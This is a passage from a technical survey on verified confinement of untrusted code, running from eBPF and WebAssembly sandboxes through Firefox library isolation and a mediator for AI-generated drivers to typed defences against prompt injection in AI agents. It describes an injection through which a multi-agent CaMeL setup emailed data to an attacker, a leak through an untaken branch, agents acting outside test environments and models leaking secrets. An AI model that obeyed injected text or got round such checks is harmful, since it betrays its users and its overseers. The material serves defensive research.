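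Jia and colleagues conclude that the kernel should stop analysing bytecode and that developers should instead write extensions in the safe part of Rust, a programming language that rules out most memory errors. A trusted compiler outside the kernel would check and sign each program, and run-time mechanisms would handle the rest. Necula and Lee had already considered signatures and objected that a signature shows only where code came from, not whether it is safe. The objection has less force if only the compiler can sign, but then the whole compiler must be trusted. The proposal also still needs trusted code between the extension and the kernel, though Jia and colleagues expect a more expressive language to need fewer helper functions.

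### Proofs about the checkers

Others have tried to prove the verifier correct. Vishwanathan and colleagues report that Agni, a verification framework, has proved the verifier's arithmetic and jump rules sound in Linux versions up to 7.1-rc1. An arithmetic rule is sound if the possible values it computes include every value the real operation can produce. Separate proofs cover the rules for known bits. *Improved Tristate Multiplication With Formalization in Rocq* (2026) presents a new multiplication rule, formalised in the proof assistant Rocq, that Linux adopted in version 6.18.

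Agni's proofs assume that at least one real value fits all five descriptions of a register. Vishwanathan and colleagues show how this assumption fails on branches that can never run. Suppose the interval for a register is 0 to 15, but its known bits fix its value at 15. When the program tested whether the value was at most 10, an older version of the verifier checked only the interval, so it explored the impossible branch and lowered the interval's maximum to 10. Combining this interval with the known bits gave a minimum of 15 and a maximum of 10. The verifier then reset the register to "any value" and kept analysing code that could never run.

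Such errors persisted for over three years and led the verifier to reject safe programs, since code that never runs can look dangerous when the verifier treats any value as possible. In one incident, Cilium, a networking system for clusters of machines, could not load valid programs after a reboot, and an entire cluster lost its connections. Vishwanathan and colleagues devised a fast test for contradictory descriptions, which slows the verifier by 1.48% on average. The test's core function, verified with Lean and an automatic solver, is now in the mainline kernel.

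The verifier also rejects some safe programs because it tracks each register's range separately. Suppose a program writes n bytes, at most 800, into an 800-byte buffer and then writes up to 800 − n bytes after them. The verifier records that n and 800 − n each lie between 0 and 800, adds the two maximums, and rejects the program because the total of 1,600 bytes exceeds the buffer.

The eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF), a set of patches for Linux, brings back proof-carrying code for these cases. When the verifier cannot show that an access is safe, the kernel writes a formula for the condition that the program reaches the access and the access is out of bounds. A solver outside the kernel proves the formula contradictory, and the kernel checks the proof. For the buffer example, the proof has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes.

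BCF's checker, however, is about 5,000 lines of C that nobody had verified. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte found 13 bugs while formalising it (*Keel*, 2026). The checker skipped some proof steps and accepted whatever conclusion the supplier wrote for them. Another bug was in a rule that simplifies comparisons between products. The rule is correct for ordinary integers but can derive a falsehood when a product overflows, as when 64 × 2 wraps around to −128 in signed 8-bit arithmetic. Cai and colleagues used this rule to build a 13-step proof that derives a contradiction without using the formula being checked. A kernel with BCF's checker accepted their forged proofs, and an attacker could use one to get any unsafe access past the check.

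Keel, a replacement for BCF's checker, comes with a Lean proof that it accepts a certificate only if the formula is contradictory, and that its C code has no memory errors. The part of the proof connecting the C code to the checker's mathematical description has 52,398 lines. In its developers' tests, Keel accepted every valid certificate that BCF's checker accepted, plus 16 more, and was 1.3 times faster inside the kernel. Its trusted base still includes the C compiler and the part of the verifier that writes the formula.

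### Termination and time limits

A checker that reads proofs from strangers must also withstand proofs designed to make it run for a very long time. Proving that the checker terminates offers little protection, because a loop that counts to 2⁶⁴ terminates but takes about 585 years at a billion iterations per second.

The verifier's limit of a million instructions applies to the instructions it analyses, and the processor may execute each of them many times, so the limit does not directly cap running time. LWN's account of bpf_loop predicted that nested loops would be unable to run nearly forever, because a loop's worst case is easy to calculate and stack depth is limited. But Jia and colleagues wrote a program with nested calls to bpf_loop that the verifier accepted, and let it run for 800 seconds. Throughout the run, the program held a lock that stops the kernel from freeing memory still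 in use elsewhere. They calculated that deeper nesting would keep such a program running for millions of years. In slides from 2023, Raj Sahu, one of Jia's co-authors, gives a simpler example in which an outer loop of 1,000 rounds, each with 100,000 inner rounds that print a message, takes about two minutes.

Counting executed instructions would be better but would still miss much of the running time. A call is one instruction in the program, but Jia and colleagues found that over half of the 249 helper functions in Linux 5.18 call at least 30 other kernel functions. Loading a word takes far longer from main memory than from the processor's cache, and waiting for a lock also takes time. Proving a limit in seconds therefore requires a model of the hardware and a time bound for every function the program can call.

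One common technique is to start the program with a number, called fuel, that it reduces at every step. The program stops when the fuel runs out. This makes termination easy to prove and the cut-off predictable, since the same input always uses the same amount of fuel. However, a legitimate input that needs more steps than its fuel allows gets no answer.

Run-time metering instead monitors the program from outside. KFlex, an extension system based on eBPF, adds a cancellation point at every backward jump, where the kernel can stop the program. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) describes Rex, a system that uses a timer on each processor core. The timer measures elapsed time regardless of what the program is doing, but stopping a program at an arbitrary moment can leave the kernel in an inconsistent state. If the extension is inside a helper function, Rex therefore waits for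 the helper to finish, so a slow helper can make the extension exceed its time limit.

Type-based cost analysis establishes the bound before the program runs. The type of each piece of data includes a number of allowed steps, and the type checker verifies that no path takes more steps than the types allow. If the invoice program takes three steps for each invoice and two to start and finish, a list type that allows three steps per invoice gives a bound of 3n + 2 steps for n invoices. For 10,000 invoices, that is 30,002 steps, which fit into one second if each step takes at most 33 microseconds. The program needs no counter and never stops halfway, but the checker must reject any program whose step count the types cannot express.

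Keel combines run-time counters with a proof. It sets one counter for time and one for memory in proportion to the size of its input, and reduces them before every loop that depends on the input, every search step in its hash table and every memory allocation. Cai and colleagues proved that total resource use never exceeds a fixed multiple of the starting values. Their model counts operations by size, so copying n bytes counts as n + 1 units. Because Keel reduces the counters before each step, the proof doesn't have to show that the hash table works efficiently. The proof of this bound took 12,863 lines, and removing the counters would speed up Keel on the ten largest certificates by only 2%.

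Running out of budget is harmless for Keel because it only causes Keel to reject the certificate, and none of the real certificates in the tests ran out. But a packet filter that runs out of budget must still do something with the packet, and an author who can exhaust the budget on purpose can choose which packets are handled that way.

### What an accepted filter may still do

The ten-line filter passes because reading the sender's address and returning 2 are both permitted. Necula and Lee's policy would accept a similar filter. Their framework allows a postcondition, a statement that must hold when the program ends, but for packet filters they set it to "true", which every result satisfies. A filter that rejects all packets also passes.

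An accepted program can do more than drop packets. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) explains that an eBPF program attached to Linux's security hooks, which the kernel calls to check whether a sensitive operation is allowed, can block the operation by returning an error code. Programs can also store data in maps, which persist between runs and are readable by programs outside the kernel, so a filter could record every address it sees for an accomplice to collect. Kernel developers have refused proposals to let unprivileged users load eBPF programs, so the person at risk is usually an administrator who installs somebody else's filter.

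Suppose the administrator wanted a filter that blocks certain ports and nothing else. With m for the contents of the maps and p for a packet, the specification would be:

for all m, p: verdict(m, p) = drop ⇔ port(p) ∈ Blocked

This is a full specification of the verdict, and it rules out the ten-line filter, because that filter drops packets to ports that are not blocked. Proof-carrying code could enforce it if the kernel replaced "true" with this formula, and for programs without loops the kernel could generate the proof obligation as before. However, each filter would now need its own specification, whereas one safety policy served all four of Necula and Lee's filters. The formula also does not restrict what the filter writes into its maps, so a filter that satisfied it could still collect addresses.

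A noninterference requirement would avoid listing ports by requiring the filter to give the same verdict to any two packets that differ only in the sender's address. The filter could still drop everything. It could also recognise a sender on the same local network by the hardware address, so the requirement would have to name every field that identifies the sender. It would also have to cover the maps, because otherwise the filter could record that a packet came from A and drop the next one, whoever sent it. But forbidding the maps to depend on the sender would also exclude an honest filter that counts packets per sender.

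## Confined code whose outputs are checked: Firefox libraries and a generated device driver

A packet filter returns only a verdict, but other confined programs return pictures, lengths, or commands for a disk. Confinement stops such a program from writing to its host's memory, but the host may still write to the wrong place itself if it uses a wrong number from the program. The results therefore need checking too.

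Occasionally, checking the output makes a proof about the code unnecessary. For example, if an untrusted routine returns an integer square root, the host can test it against Jaeger and Hardin's specification with two multiplications, and only the right answer passes. Most results are harder to check. Checking every pixel from an image decoder would mean decoding the image again, though a disk command can be compared with the request that led to it.

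### Software fault isolation and WebAssembly

The usual way to confine a program is to run it in a separate process and rely on the kernel to isolate its memory, but calls between processes are slow. Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues (2020), in *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer*, measured 0.02 microseconds for an empty function call, 0.22 for a call into a sandbox within the same process, and 7.4 for a call to another process using standard synchronisation.

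Such a sandbox uses software fault isolation, which dates from 1993. A compiler or rewriting tool adds instructions that keep the untrusted code's memory accesses inside one region. Suppose the region is 65,536 bytes long and starts at address S. Before each store, an added instruction keeps only the lowest 16 bits of the offset, and the program then writes to S plus the result. An offset of 70,000 becomes 4,464, so the store lands inside the region, where it can damage only the untrusted code's own data. The added instructions can instead stop the program if the offset is too large.

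Neither method works if the program can jump past the added instruction to the store, so software fault isolation must also restrict where the program can jump. This restriction is called control-flow integrity.

WebAssembly, a portable bytecode that browsers can run, makes both restrictions easier to impose. Compilers for C, Rust, Go and many other languages can produce it. It has fewer than 200 instructions, while x64, the instruction set of most desktop processors, has roughly 1,500 to 6,000. A WebAssembly module uses 32-bit offsets to address its linear memory, a sequence of bytes numbered from zero. It keeps its global variables and call stack separate from this memory and accesses them with different instructions. A jump can go only to the boundary of a block or loop that encloses it, and an indirect call selects a function by its position in a table.

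A module also can't open a file or send a message by itself. It can call only the functions its host supplies. *Exploring the Use of WebAssembly in HPC* (2023) points out that the host can use these functions to apply its own access policy.

Lucet, a compiler from WebAssembly to x64, confines memory accesses mostly through memory layout. It reserves 8 GB of addresses for each module. The first 4 GB are usable, and the rest is a guard region, where any access makes the processor raise a fault and return control to the host. The compiled code computes an address by adding two offsets to the start of the reserved region. If each offset is below 2³², their sum is below 2³³, or 8 GB, so the access falls in either the usable half or the guard region. The compiler only has to keep both offsets below 2³². On x64 this adds almost no overhead, because writing to the lower half of a 64-bit register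 clears the upper half.

### Checking the machine code or proving the compiler

All this protects the host only if the compiler is correct. *Provably-Safe Multilingual Software Sandboxing using WebAssembly* (Bosamiya, Lim and Parno, 2022) lists bugs in Safari, Chrome, and the compilers Lucet and Wasmtime that let a crafted module read or corrupt memory it should not reach, or run arbitrary code. Proving a whole optimising compiler correct is a lot of work. The proof of CompCert, a verified C compiler, took about 100,000 lines and six person-years.

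*Доверя́й, но проверя́й* (Russian for "trust, but verify"), a 2021 paper by Johnson, Thien and colleagues, describes VeriWasm, a tool that checks the machine code Lucet produces. Accesses to linear memory, the stack and global variables must stay within their regions, and jumps, calls and returns must go only to valid targets.

To check linear memory, VeriWasm gives each register one of three labels: "start of linear memory", "below 2³²" or "unknown". At the beginning of a function, the register that holds the start of memory is labeled "start of linear memory" and all others are "unknown". An instruction that truncates a register to 32 bits changes its label to "below 2³²". VeriWasm accepts a load if one part of the address is the start of memory and every other part is below 2³². After a call, it labels the registers "unknown" again because the called function may have changed them.

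Google's earlier Native Client made this analysis simpler by keeping each check in the same 32-byte block as the access it protected. Lucet moves and removes checks to make the code faster, so VeriWasm has to follow values through the whole function. VeriWasm runs once per module and doesn't slow the module's code. Johnson and colleagues tried it on 103 programs from customers of Fastly, a content-delivery company, and on two libraries used in Firefox, and reported no false alarms.

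VeriWasm has a Coq proof that it accepts only safe programs, but according to Bosamiya and colleagues, it missed a bug that allowed an escape from both Lucet and Wasmtime. They attribute this to its specification, which modelled signed numbers incorrectly. The same 32 bits can represent either a number above two billion or a negative number. If the processor extends them to 64 bits as a negative number, the resulting address lies below the start of the sandbox. The Coq proof could not catch the error because it relied on the same specification.

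Bosamiya and colleagues instead built two compilers whose output is confined by construction. One, vWasm, compiles WebAssembly to x64 and comes with a proof in F*, a language for verified programming. In simplified form, the theorem is:

for all programs c and all n: running compile(c) for n steps from a safe starting state causes no illegal access

The theorem covers every input program, including malicious ones, and does not require the compiled program to compute what the input program computes. Most of the compiler can therefore remain unverified. An unverified front end can translate and optimise the program in any way, a verified pass then adds the sandbox checks, and a short trusted component prints the assembly code.

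The other compiler, rWasm, translates WebAssembly into the safe part of Rust, which the Rust compiler then compiles. It doesn't need its own proof, because safe Rust rules out stray memory accesses as long as the Rust compiler is correct.

| | vWasm | rWasm |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | about 14,800 | about 3,700 |
| Development time | two person-years | one person-month |
| Main trusted parts | F*, its solver, the x64 model, the assembly printer, the assembler | the Rust compiler |
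| Time to convert a GIF to a JPEG, relative to unconfined code | 3.8 times | 1.3 times |

On 30 numerical programs, code compiled by vWasm ran 3.5 to 7.5 times slower than code from other WebAssembly compilers. Switching off the sandbox checks changed the running time by only 0.2%, and Bosamiya and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the unverified front end, which does little optimisation. On average, rWasm's code was 3% to 26% slower than code from three of the four fastest compilers, while the fastest compiler's code ran almost twice as fast as rWasm's.

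### Attacks that these proofs leave out

Bosamiya and colleagues also tested vWasm on randomly generated WebAssembly programs that check their own results. They found more than 15 errors that could make a compiled program compute something wrong, but none that threatened the sandbox. A user who ran the invoice program through an early version of vWasm could therefore have received a wrong total even though the proof of confinement was valid.

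The confinement also has limits. A processor often predicts the result of a check and runs ahead before the check finishes. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results, but the data it loaded can leave traces in the cache, which an attacker may be able to detect by timing later accesses. Spectre and similar attacks exploit this speculative execution. A sandbox check that uses a branch can therefore fail briefly even though the program never makes an illegal access in the proof's model. Bosamiya and colleagues exclude speculative execution, other side channels, hardware faults and excessive resource use. Narayan and colleagues also exclude side channels and speculative attacks. They think software fault isolation makes many speculative attacks harder, but that an attacker could still use code outside the sandbox to leak data.

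The vWasm theorem also doesn't cover cases where bad data from the confined program causes the host to misuse its own powers. Firefox had many places where this could happen.

### Untrusted libraries in Firefox

Firefox relies on dozens of libraries to decode images, sound, video and fonts, nearly all written in C. Their authors are mostly honest, but a malicious file can exploit a bug and take control of the library. In 2018, contestants at a hacking competition broke into Firefox through a bug in an audio decoder. The decoder ran in the same process as the web page, so an attacker who controlled it also controlled the page, which might be the user's webmail.

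Narayan and colleagues treat each library as though the attacker had written it. They argue that an attacker who takes over a confined image decoder can at worst change how images look. But Firefox's developers had assumed that the libraries were trustworthy. The researchers' first attempts at confinement left numerous holes, many of which they found only after building a tool to look for them.

That tool, RLBox, is a C++ library that gives every value coming out of a sandbox the type "tainted". Adding two numbers gives a tainted result if either is tainted. Firefox will not compile if its code branches on a tainted value or uses one where it needs an ordinary value. To remove the taint, a developer normally writes a validator, a short function that checks the value and returns an ordinary one. RLBox automatically checks that pointers point into the sandbox. The method resembles the type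 systems for noninterference that Sabelfeld and Myers survey, but it tracks untrusted data coming in rather than secret data going out.

### A length from an image decoder

When libjpeg, the JPEG decoder in Firefox, reaches part of a file that it doesn't need, such as information about the camera, it calls a Firefox function and passes it num_bytes, the number of bytes to skip. The function compares num_bytes with the number of unread bytes in its buffer. If num_bytes is larger, the function handles that case separately. Otherwise it moves its reading position forward by num_bytes.

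Suppose 1,000 bytes are unread and a compromised libjpeg passes −50,000. This is less than 1,000, so Firefox moves its reading position back by 50,000 bytes. If the buffer is smaller than that, the position now lies outside it, among Firefox's other data, even though the library never left its sandbox.

With RLBox, num_bytes arrives tainted, and the comparison doesn't compile until a developer writes a validator. The validator could require

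0 ≤ num_bytes

This closes the hole as long as the number of unread bytes also comes from Firefox's own memory, because the library could change a number stored in the memory they share.

A validator is a small piece of functional specification that Firefox checks each time the library returns a value. This one is very loose. If the camera information takes up 300 bytes, the library should return 300, but 299 also passes, and the decoder then misreads what follows. Firefox could check the exact length by working it out from the file, but the validator would then duplicate a little of the JPEG decoder, and one that checked every result exactly would duplicate all of it.

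Narayan and colleagues distinguish two styles of validator, using another of libjpeg's values, the number of the row it has reached. Firefox multiplies this number by the image's width to find where to write the next row. An image 800 pixels wide and 600 high has 480,000 pixels, and its last row starts at pixel 479,200. A validator in one style requires only that the row fits into the image buffer:

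0 ≤ row × 800 ≤ 479,200

This is memory safety, and it would be the same for any image format. A validator in the other style enforces the rule in libjpeg's specification that the row number never exceeds the image's height, here 600. This check allows row 600, which would start just past the end of the buffer, so it is enough only because the surrounding loop stops at 600. The approach assumes that Firefox's decoder behaves correctly as long as libjpeg follows its specification.

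Either check can fail if the library changes the row number after the check but before Firefox uses it. This is possible because the number is in shared memory and the library may run on another thread. RLBox therefore lets a developer freeze a value. It copies the value into Firefox's memory and, each time Firefox uses it, checks that the shared original hasn't changed.

The browser does not check the pixels themselves, because every sequence of bytes is a valid picture, so a compromised decoder could change a digit in a scanned bill. The decompression library zlib is more dangerous, because some of its output is JavaScript that the browser will run. Rather than try to validate that output, Narayan and colleagues use a separate sandbox for each combination of page process, library, content type and web origin (roughly, the site the content came from). A malicious file that takes over zlib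 can then tamper only with content from its own origin.

For six libraries, RLBox found 100 places that needed validation. These required 35 different validators, averaging two to four lines each. Narayan and colleagues call writing the validators the hardest part of the work because it requires knowing what each value means. Moving a library into a sandbox took a little over two days on average. Pages loaded 3% more slowly, and peak memory use rose by 25%. In 2020, Firefox began shipping a font library confined by WebAssembly. The library's code ran 85% slower, but users would not notice because fonts are a small part of loading a page. The security of this approach assumes that the validators are correct, which nobody proved.

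### A driver that may only propose commands

Unlike a bad picture, which can be replaced, a disk write to the wrong place destroys data. In *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects*, Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler (2026) discuss device drivers that a language model writes from a specification and rewrites for each machine. They assume that the code may be hostile, for example because somebody compromised the provider or poisoned the training data. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had acted outside their test environments.

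In the proposed design, the driver has no access to the device and can only propose commands to a mediator, a fixed, handwritten program that issues a command only if the specification would have produced it. For a disk write, the specification takes the operation, block number, length and memory buffer from the kernel's request, and the driver chooses only which free slot in the device's queue to use.

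Suppose the kernel requests a write of eight blocks from buffer B, starting at block 100. The mediator passes the request to the driver, which requests a list of the free slots. The mediator returns the list with a token that the driver can't forge, tied to this request and to the state that the driver read. The driver then proposes a write of eight blocks from buffer B, starting at block 200. The mediator checks that the token is still valid and compares the proposal with its own copy of the kernel's request. Because the starting blocks differ, it rejects the proposal before anything reaches the disk.

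Other safeguards would miss this error. The hardware that limits which memory a device may read would allow the read, because B is the right buffer. A monitor that only checks for illegal device commands would allow the write, because block 200 exists. Tests would catch the error only if they happened to trigger it.

If the proposal is correct, the mediator issues the command itself and reads the result from the device. The specification lists the possible results of a write: success, an error that leaves the disk unchanged, or a partial write of some blocks. It also defines what the kernel receives in each case, so the driver can't misreport the result.

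This arrangement works only if the mediator can interpret what it approves. Hu and colleagues give six conditions for this and note that device commands can meet all six, while a file system's writes to individual disk blocks fail several.

| Condition | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility | Each effect shows which operation it belongs to | The same block write could create a directory, delete one or corrupt it |
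| Spec-input observability | The mediator sees every input that the specification refers to | Block writes don't show which user made the request, so the mediator can't check permissions |
| Correlatability | Effects can be grouped into operations and put in order | Several operations mix their unlabelled block writes |
| Completeness | Every visible change passes through the mediator | The driver can write directly to memory that it shares with the host |
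| Outcome enumerability | The specification lists every possible result | The device returns a result that is not on the list, and the mediator has to guess |
| Explicit durability | Making data survive a crash is a separate command | The data reached the device, but a crash erases it |

Hu and colleagues object to proving the driver correct mainly because each rewritten driver would need a new proof, whereas the mediator stays the same. They add that models of real hardware are incomplete, that compilers are rarely verified, and that the code that runs may not be the code that was proved correct. They accept that a system verified down to a trusted model of the machine would not need a mediator. The mediator shares some of these difficulties, since it needs a correct specification, a trusted compiler, and trusted code that turns approved commands into signals for the device. Hu and colleagues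 do not claim that this trusted base is smaller.

It is not yet known whether the approach is practical. Hu and colleagues describe their work as a position paper, without formal semantics, a mechanised proof, an implementation or measurements. The mediator checks and issues commands one at a time, and nobody has measured how much this slows a fast disk. The intended guarantee is that the commands issued so far always form the beginning of a sequence that the specification allows. It does not cover availability, since a hostile driver can propose nothing, nor does it cover timing channels or errors in the specification.

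The choice of slot can also leak information. By McIver and Morgan's rule, the choice among 64 free slots can carry up to log₂ 64 = 6 bits per command to anyone who sees the queue. The specification could require the driver to use the lowest free slot, much as sorting the list fixes the leak in the account listing. But Hu and colleagues expect a generated driver to tune its queueing strategy, among other things, for each machine, so a specification that fixed every choice would remove part of the reason for generating the driver.

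### What a monitor cannot enforce

The mediator performs what Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) calls execution monitoring. It watches the steps of a single run and stops the program before the program breaks a rule. The eBPF verifier instead analyses a program before it runs.

Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce. A monitor observes only one run, so the rule must be a trace property, which each run satisfies or violates by itself. No later step may repair a violation, because the program might stop before that step. Every violation must also be detectable after finitely many steps. Rules that meet these conditions are called safety properties, and a monitor can enforce only these, though not all of them. Schneider's example is a rule against sending any message after reading a file. The monitor has two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and rejects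 every send in the second state.

Noninterference is not a trace property, so no monitor can enforce it exactly. The malicious account-listing program outputs a permitted list in every run, so a monitor would detect no violation.

Availability is also a problem. The requirement that nobody waits forever is not a safety property, because any wait might still end. A five-second limit on waits is a safety property, so a monitor can detect when a driver exceeds it. But stopping the driver doesn't write the block, so the mediator would need a fallback, such as a simpler driver. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues) refines Schneider's theory by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time.

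As Schneider notes, a monitor can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter rule. If a program may not send messages after reading a file, for example, nothing from the file can escape in a message. But this rule also forbids harmless runs, such as one in which the invoice program reads a batch and then sends the firm its total.

The firm could instead remove the customers' names before the program sees the batch. Confinement would then be enough to protect the names, because the program's behaviour can't depend on something it can't read. The firm would also have to remove anything that the names have influenced. If the batch is in alphabetical order by customer, for example, the order of the amounts still reveals something about the names. This approach doesn't work for the login manager, which needs the stored passwords, so somebody has to analyse its code to establish noninterference.

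## AI agents' programs checked for where secret data can flow

A checker can carry out that analysis without knowing what the program is for. *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis* (Volpano, Smith and Irvine, 1996) does this with a type system, a set of rules that a compiler applies to source code. Its rules stop a program from passing secret data to public variables, much as ordinary type rules stop a program from adding a number to a name.

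### Labels, assignments and branches

Every variable has a label, L for public or H for secret, which stays the same while the program runs. An expression is secret if any variable in it is secret. With L below H, the rule for assignments is:

x := e passes if label(e) ≤ label(x)

Public data may move into a secret variable, but secret data may not move into a public one.

This rule alone would accept Sabelfeld and Myers's program that sets a public variable to 1 if a secret bit is 1, because only a constant moves into the variable. Volpano and colleagues therefore also require that if a condition is secret, both of its branches assign only to secret variables. The same requirement applies to loops.

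The program that leaks a password through the order of an account list violates the branching rule. In the simplified version below, the password is secret and every other variable is public.

| | Line | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | sorted := sort(accounts) | passes, public to public |
| 2 | reversed := reverse(sorted) | passes, public to public |
| 3 | if password < guess then out := sorted else out := reversed | fails, because the condition is secret and both branches assign to a public variable |

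Both assignments in line 3 would pass on their own, since both lists are public. The checker rejects the line because its condition uses the password, without needing information about which order is correct. If the developer relabels *out* as secret, the line passes, but the program can no longer show the list to ordinary users. The assignment rule also rejects the version that writes an encoded password into the output variable, even though the program later overwrites it.

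The 1996 language computes only with integers, and each feature added to it needs its own rule. *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* gives the example of a program that writes a 1 into a public array of zeros, at the position given by a secret number, and then learns the number by searching for the 1. The 1 is a public constant, so the rule for arrays must also consider the label of the position.

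Volpano and colleagues proved that every program that passes their rules satisfies noninterference for the final public values, provided the program terminates. This holds even if the program's author is hostile. The user has to label the inputs and outputs, because an author who could label a password public could leak it. A tool can infer the other labels.

The condition about termination leaves a gap. With a secret variable h, the following loop passes:

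while password < guess do h := 0

The program runs forever if the password comes before *guess*, so anyone who notices that it has hung learns one bit about the password. The rules also accept programs that leak secrets through their running time.

### CaMeL: a trusted plan and untrusted data

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as functions that read a database or send a message. Many agents now write short programs that call these tools. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or database entry, hoping the agent will follow them when it reads the text.

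CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), divides the agent's work between two models. A planning model sees the user's request but none of the data, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). A quarantined model reads the data but cannot call tools. A custom interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from, and applies a policy before each tool call. For example, a policy might forbid emailing private data to anyone not authorised to read it.

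Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize job applicants and send the summary to Julie on Slack. The planner writes a program that queries the database, passes the rows to the quarantined model, and sends the result to Julie. If one row contains an instruction to email everything to an outsider, the quarantined model may write a misleading summary, but it cannot send email, and the program has no line that does. The data can affect which of the program's branches runs, but it cannot add new steps.

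CaMeL treats the data as untrusted and the planner as trusted. A policy may also stop a bad plan, but the protection against hijacking depends on the planner receiving only trusted text.

That condition can fail when agents give each other work. Peters-Gill and colleagues built the same applicant task from three agents, each running CaMeL without additional policies. One queried the database, another sent notifications, and a third directed them. The directing agent put the summary into the text of its request to the notification agent. The notification agent's planner treated all of that text, including the attacker's instructions, as instructions from its user, and wrote a program that also emailed the data to the attacker's address. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by passing instructions and untrusted values through separate channels. On their multi-agent benchmark, attacks succeeded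 in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with the new protocol.

### A leak through the branch that did not run

Garby, Gordon and Sands found a gap in how CaMeL tracks secrets (*The LLMbda Calculus*, 2026). If a condition is secret, the interpreter marks the variables that the chosen branch changes, but not those that the other branch would have changed. The following program uses a trick known since the 1970s to reveal whether a secret bank balance exceeds a threshold.

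| Line | Balance above the threshold | Balance not above it |
|---|---|---|
| rich = True, tmp = True | both public | both public |
| if balance > threshold: tmp = False | tmp is False and secret | does not run |
| if tmp: rich = False | does not run, so rich stays True and public | rich is False and public |
| if rich: send email | sends the email | does not run |

The interpreter allows the email because *rich* is public in both runs. Volpano and colleagues' rules would reject the program before it ran. Under them, the second line requires *tmp* to be secret, which requires *rich* to be secret, so the last line would send a public message under a secret condition.

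An honest planner would be unlikely to write these lines by accident, so the gap matters most when the author is hostile. CaMeL's retry loop has a related weakness that does not require the first program to be hostile. When a program fails, CaMeL asks the planner for another, and the error from the failed attempt can depend on the data. The loop runs outside the interpreter, so the interpreter starts each attempt with no record of what the planner learned from earlier ones. CaMeL censors the error messages but gives no formal guarantee. Garby and colleagues point out that whether a policy blocked an attempt can also reveal one bit of the secret, and that repeated attempts could reveal all of it.

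Their alternative is LLMbda, a small language in which the conversation with the model has a label too. A program that has branched on a secret may not add to a public conversation. Garby and colleagues proved noninterference in Lean for every program in the language, including programs that ask a model for code and then run it. The theorem holds whatever the model writes, so the code's author can be untrusted. It also covers the interpreter that calls the model. Like the 1996 result, it permits leaks through termination, but it limits them by the probability that the program fails to finish.

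### Checking the agent's program before it runs

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that CaMeL should replace its restricted Python with a purpose-built language, because Python's exceptions and run-time types make it hard to analyse data flows before a program runs. Several groups have instead adapted existing languages with strong type systems.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system that uses Scala 3. In TACIT, a capability is a value that a program must hold to do something. For example, a program needs a file handle to access a file. A function's type lists the capabilities it can use. A function with an empty list is pure, meaning it can compute a result but cannot write a file, send a message or otherwise affect anything outside itself.

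TACIT wraps secret data in a sealed container that a program can process only with pure functions, whose results are also sealed. In the login manager, a hostile author could compare the password with *guess* inside such a function and use the result to order the accounts. But the list would stay sealed, and printing it would show the agent only a row of asterisks. If the function contained code to send the password over the network, the compiler would reject the whole program.

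TACIT assumes that the model writing the code, and anything that model reads, may be malicious. It trusts the compiler, the library that defines the capabilities, and an optional local model that may read secrets. Odersky and colleagues tested two models on 12 ordinary tasks, each combined with 10 injections, and on 11 requests to leak secrets. With sealed data, neither model leaked anything in 131 trials. Without sealing, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked in two trials and MiniMax M2.5 in eleven.

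In these trials, the types stopped the attacks that the models attempted, but this is weak evidence of protection against an author who searches for flaws in the compiler. Machine-checked proofs exist for the underlying type system, but there is not yet a proof that TACIT's restricted version of Scala provides the promised isolation.

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same type system wherever a running program requests code from a model. It also treats the model and its code as untrusted. The compiler accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole, so rejected code has no effects. In one example, the model writes code that subtracts 50 from a balance and then returns text where the surrounding program needs a number. The compiler rejects the code, and the balance stays at 100. A monitor that caught the mistake during the run would do so only after the balance had changed.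 On one benchmark, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the generated code, and the model tried again using the error messages.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) presents ELBA, which requires agents to write Haskell. The types limit which operations a program can perform, and an existing information-flow library tracks labels as the program runs. Unlike CaMeL's planner, an ELBA agent can read data, write another program in response, and continue with whatever permissions the labels still allow. The paper's proof treats the model as an arbitrary function from prompts to programs, so the code's author is untrusted here too. The proof assumes that Haskell's type system is sound.

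### How much useful work the checks prevent

Any general rule of this kind rejects some harmless programs. The assignment out := password − password always produces 0, but the 1996 rules reject it because the expression contains a secret. They also reject a branch on a secret whose two sides do the same thing.

Researchers usually measure how much these checks reduce agents' task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, workspace, Slack and travel tools. It combines user tasks with injected instructions and records whether the agent completes the user's task and whether it carries out the attacker's task. In CaMeL's original evaluation, as Odersky and colleagues report it, OpenAI's o4-mini completed between 62.5% and 81.4% of tasks in each of the four settings. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed about half the tasks in three settings and 1.4% in travel. One injection succeeded in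 1,926 trials.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as performing tasks about as well as an undefended agent, but it did worse in later reruns. In *AgentSys* (2026), CaMeL with GPT-4o-mini stopped all attacks but completed 30% of harmless tasks, less than half the undefended agent's share. In a similar rerun in *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks and completed 29 of 97 harmless tasks.

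A weak planner explains part of the loss, since planning without seeing the data is difficult. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their extension of CaMeL reduced the strongest models' performance only slightly, but they tested it without policies. Zhou and colleagues ran CaMeL and ELBA with newer models on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, with and without policies, and counted the tasks completed when nobody attacked.

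| Model | CaMeL, no policies | CaMeL, policies | ELBA, no policies | ELBA, policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15 | 5 | 18 | 10 |
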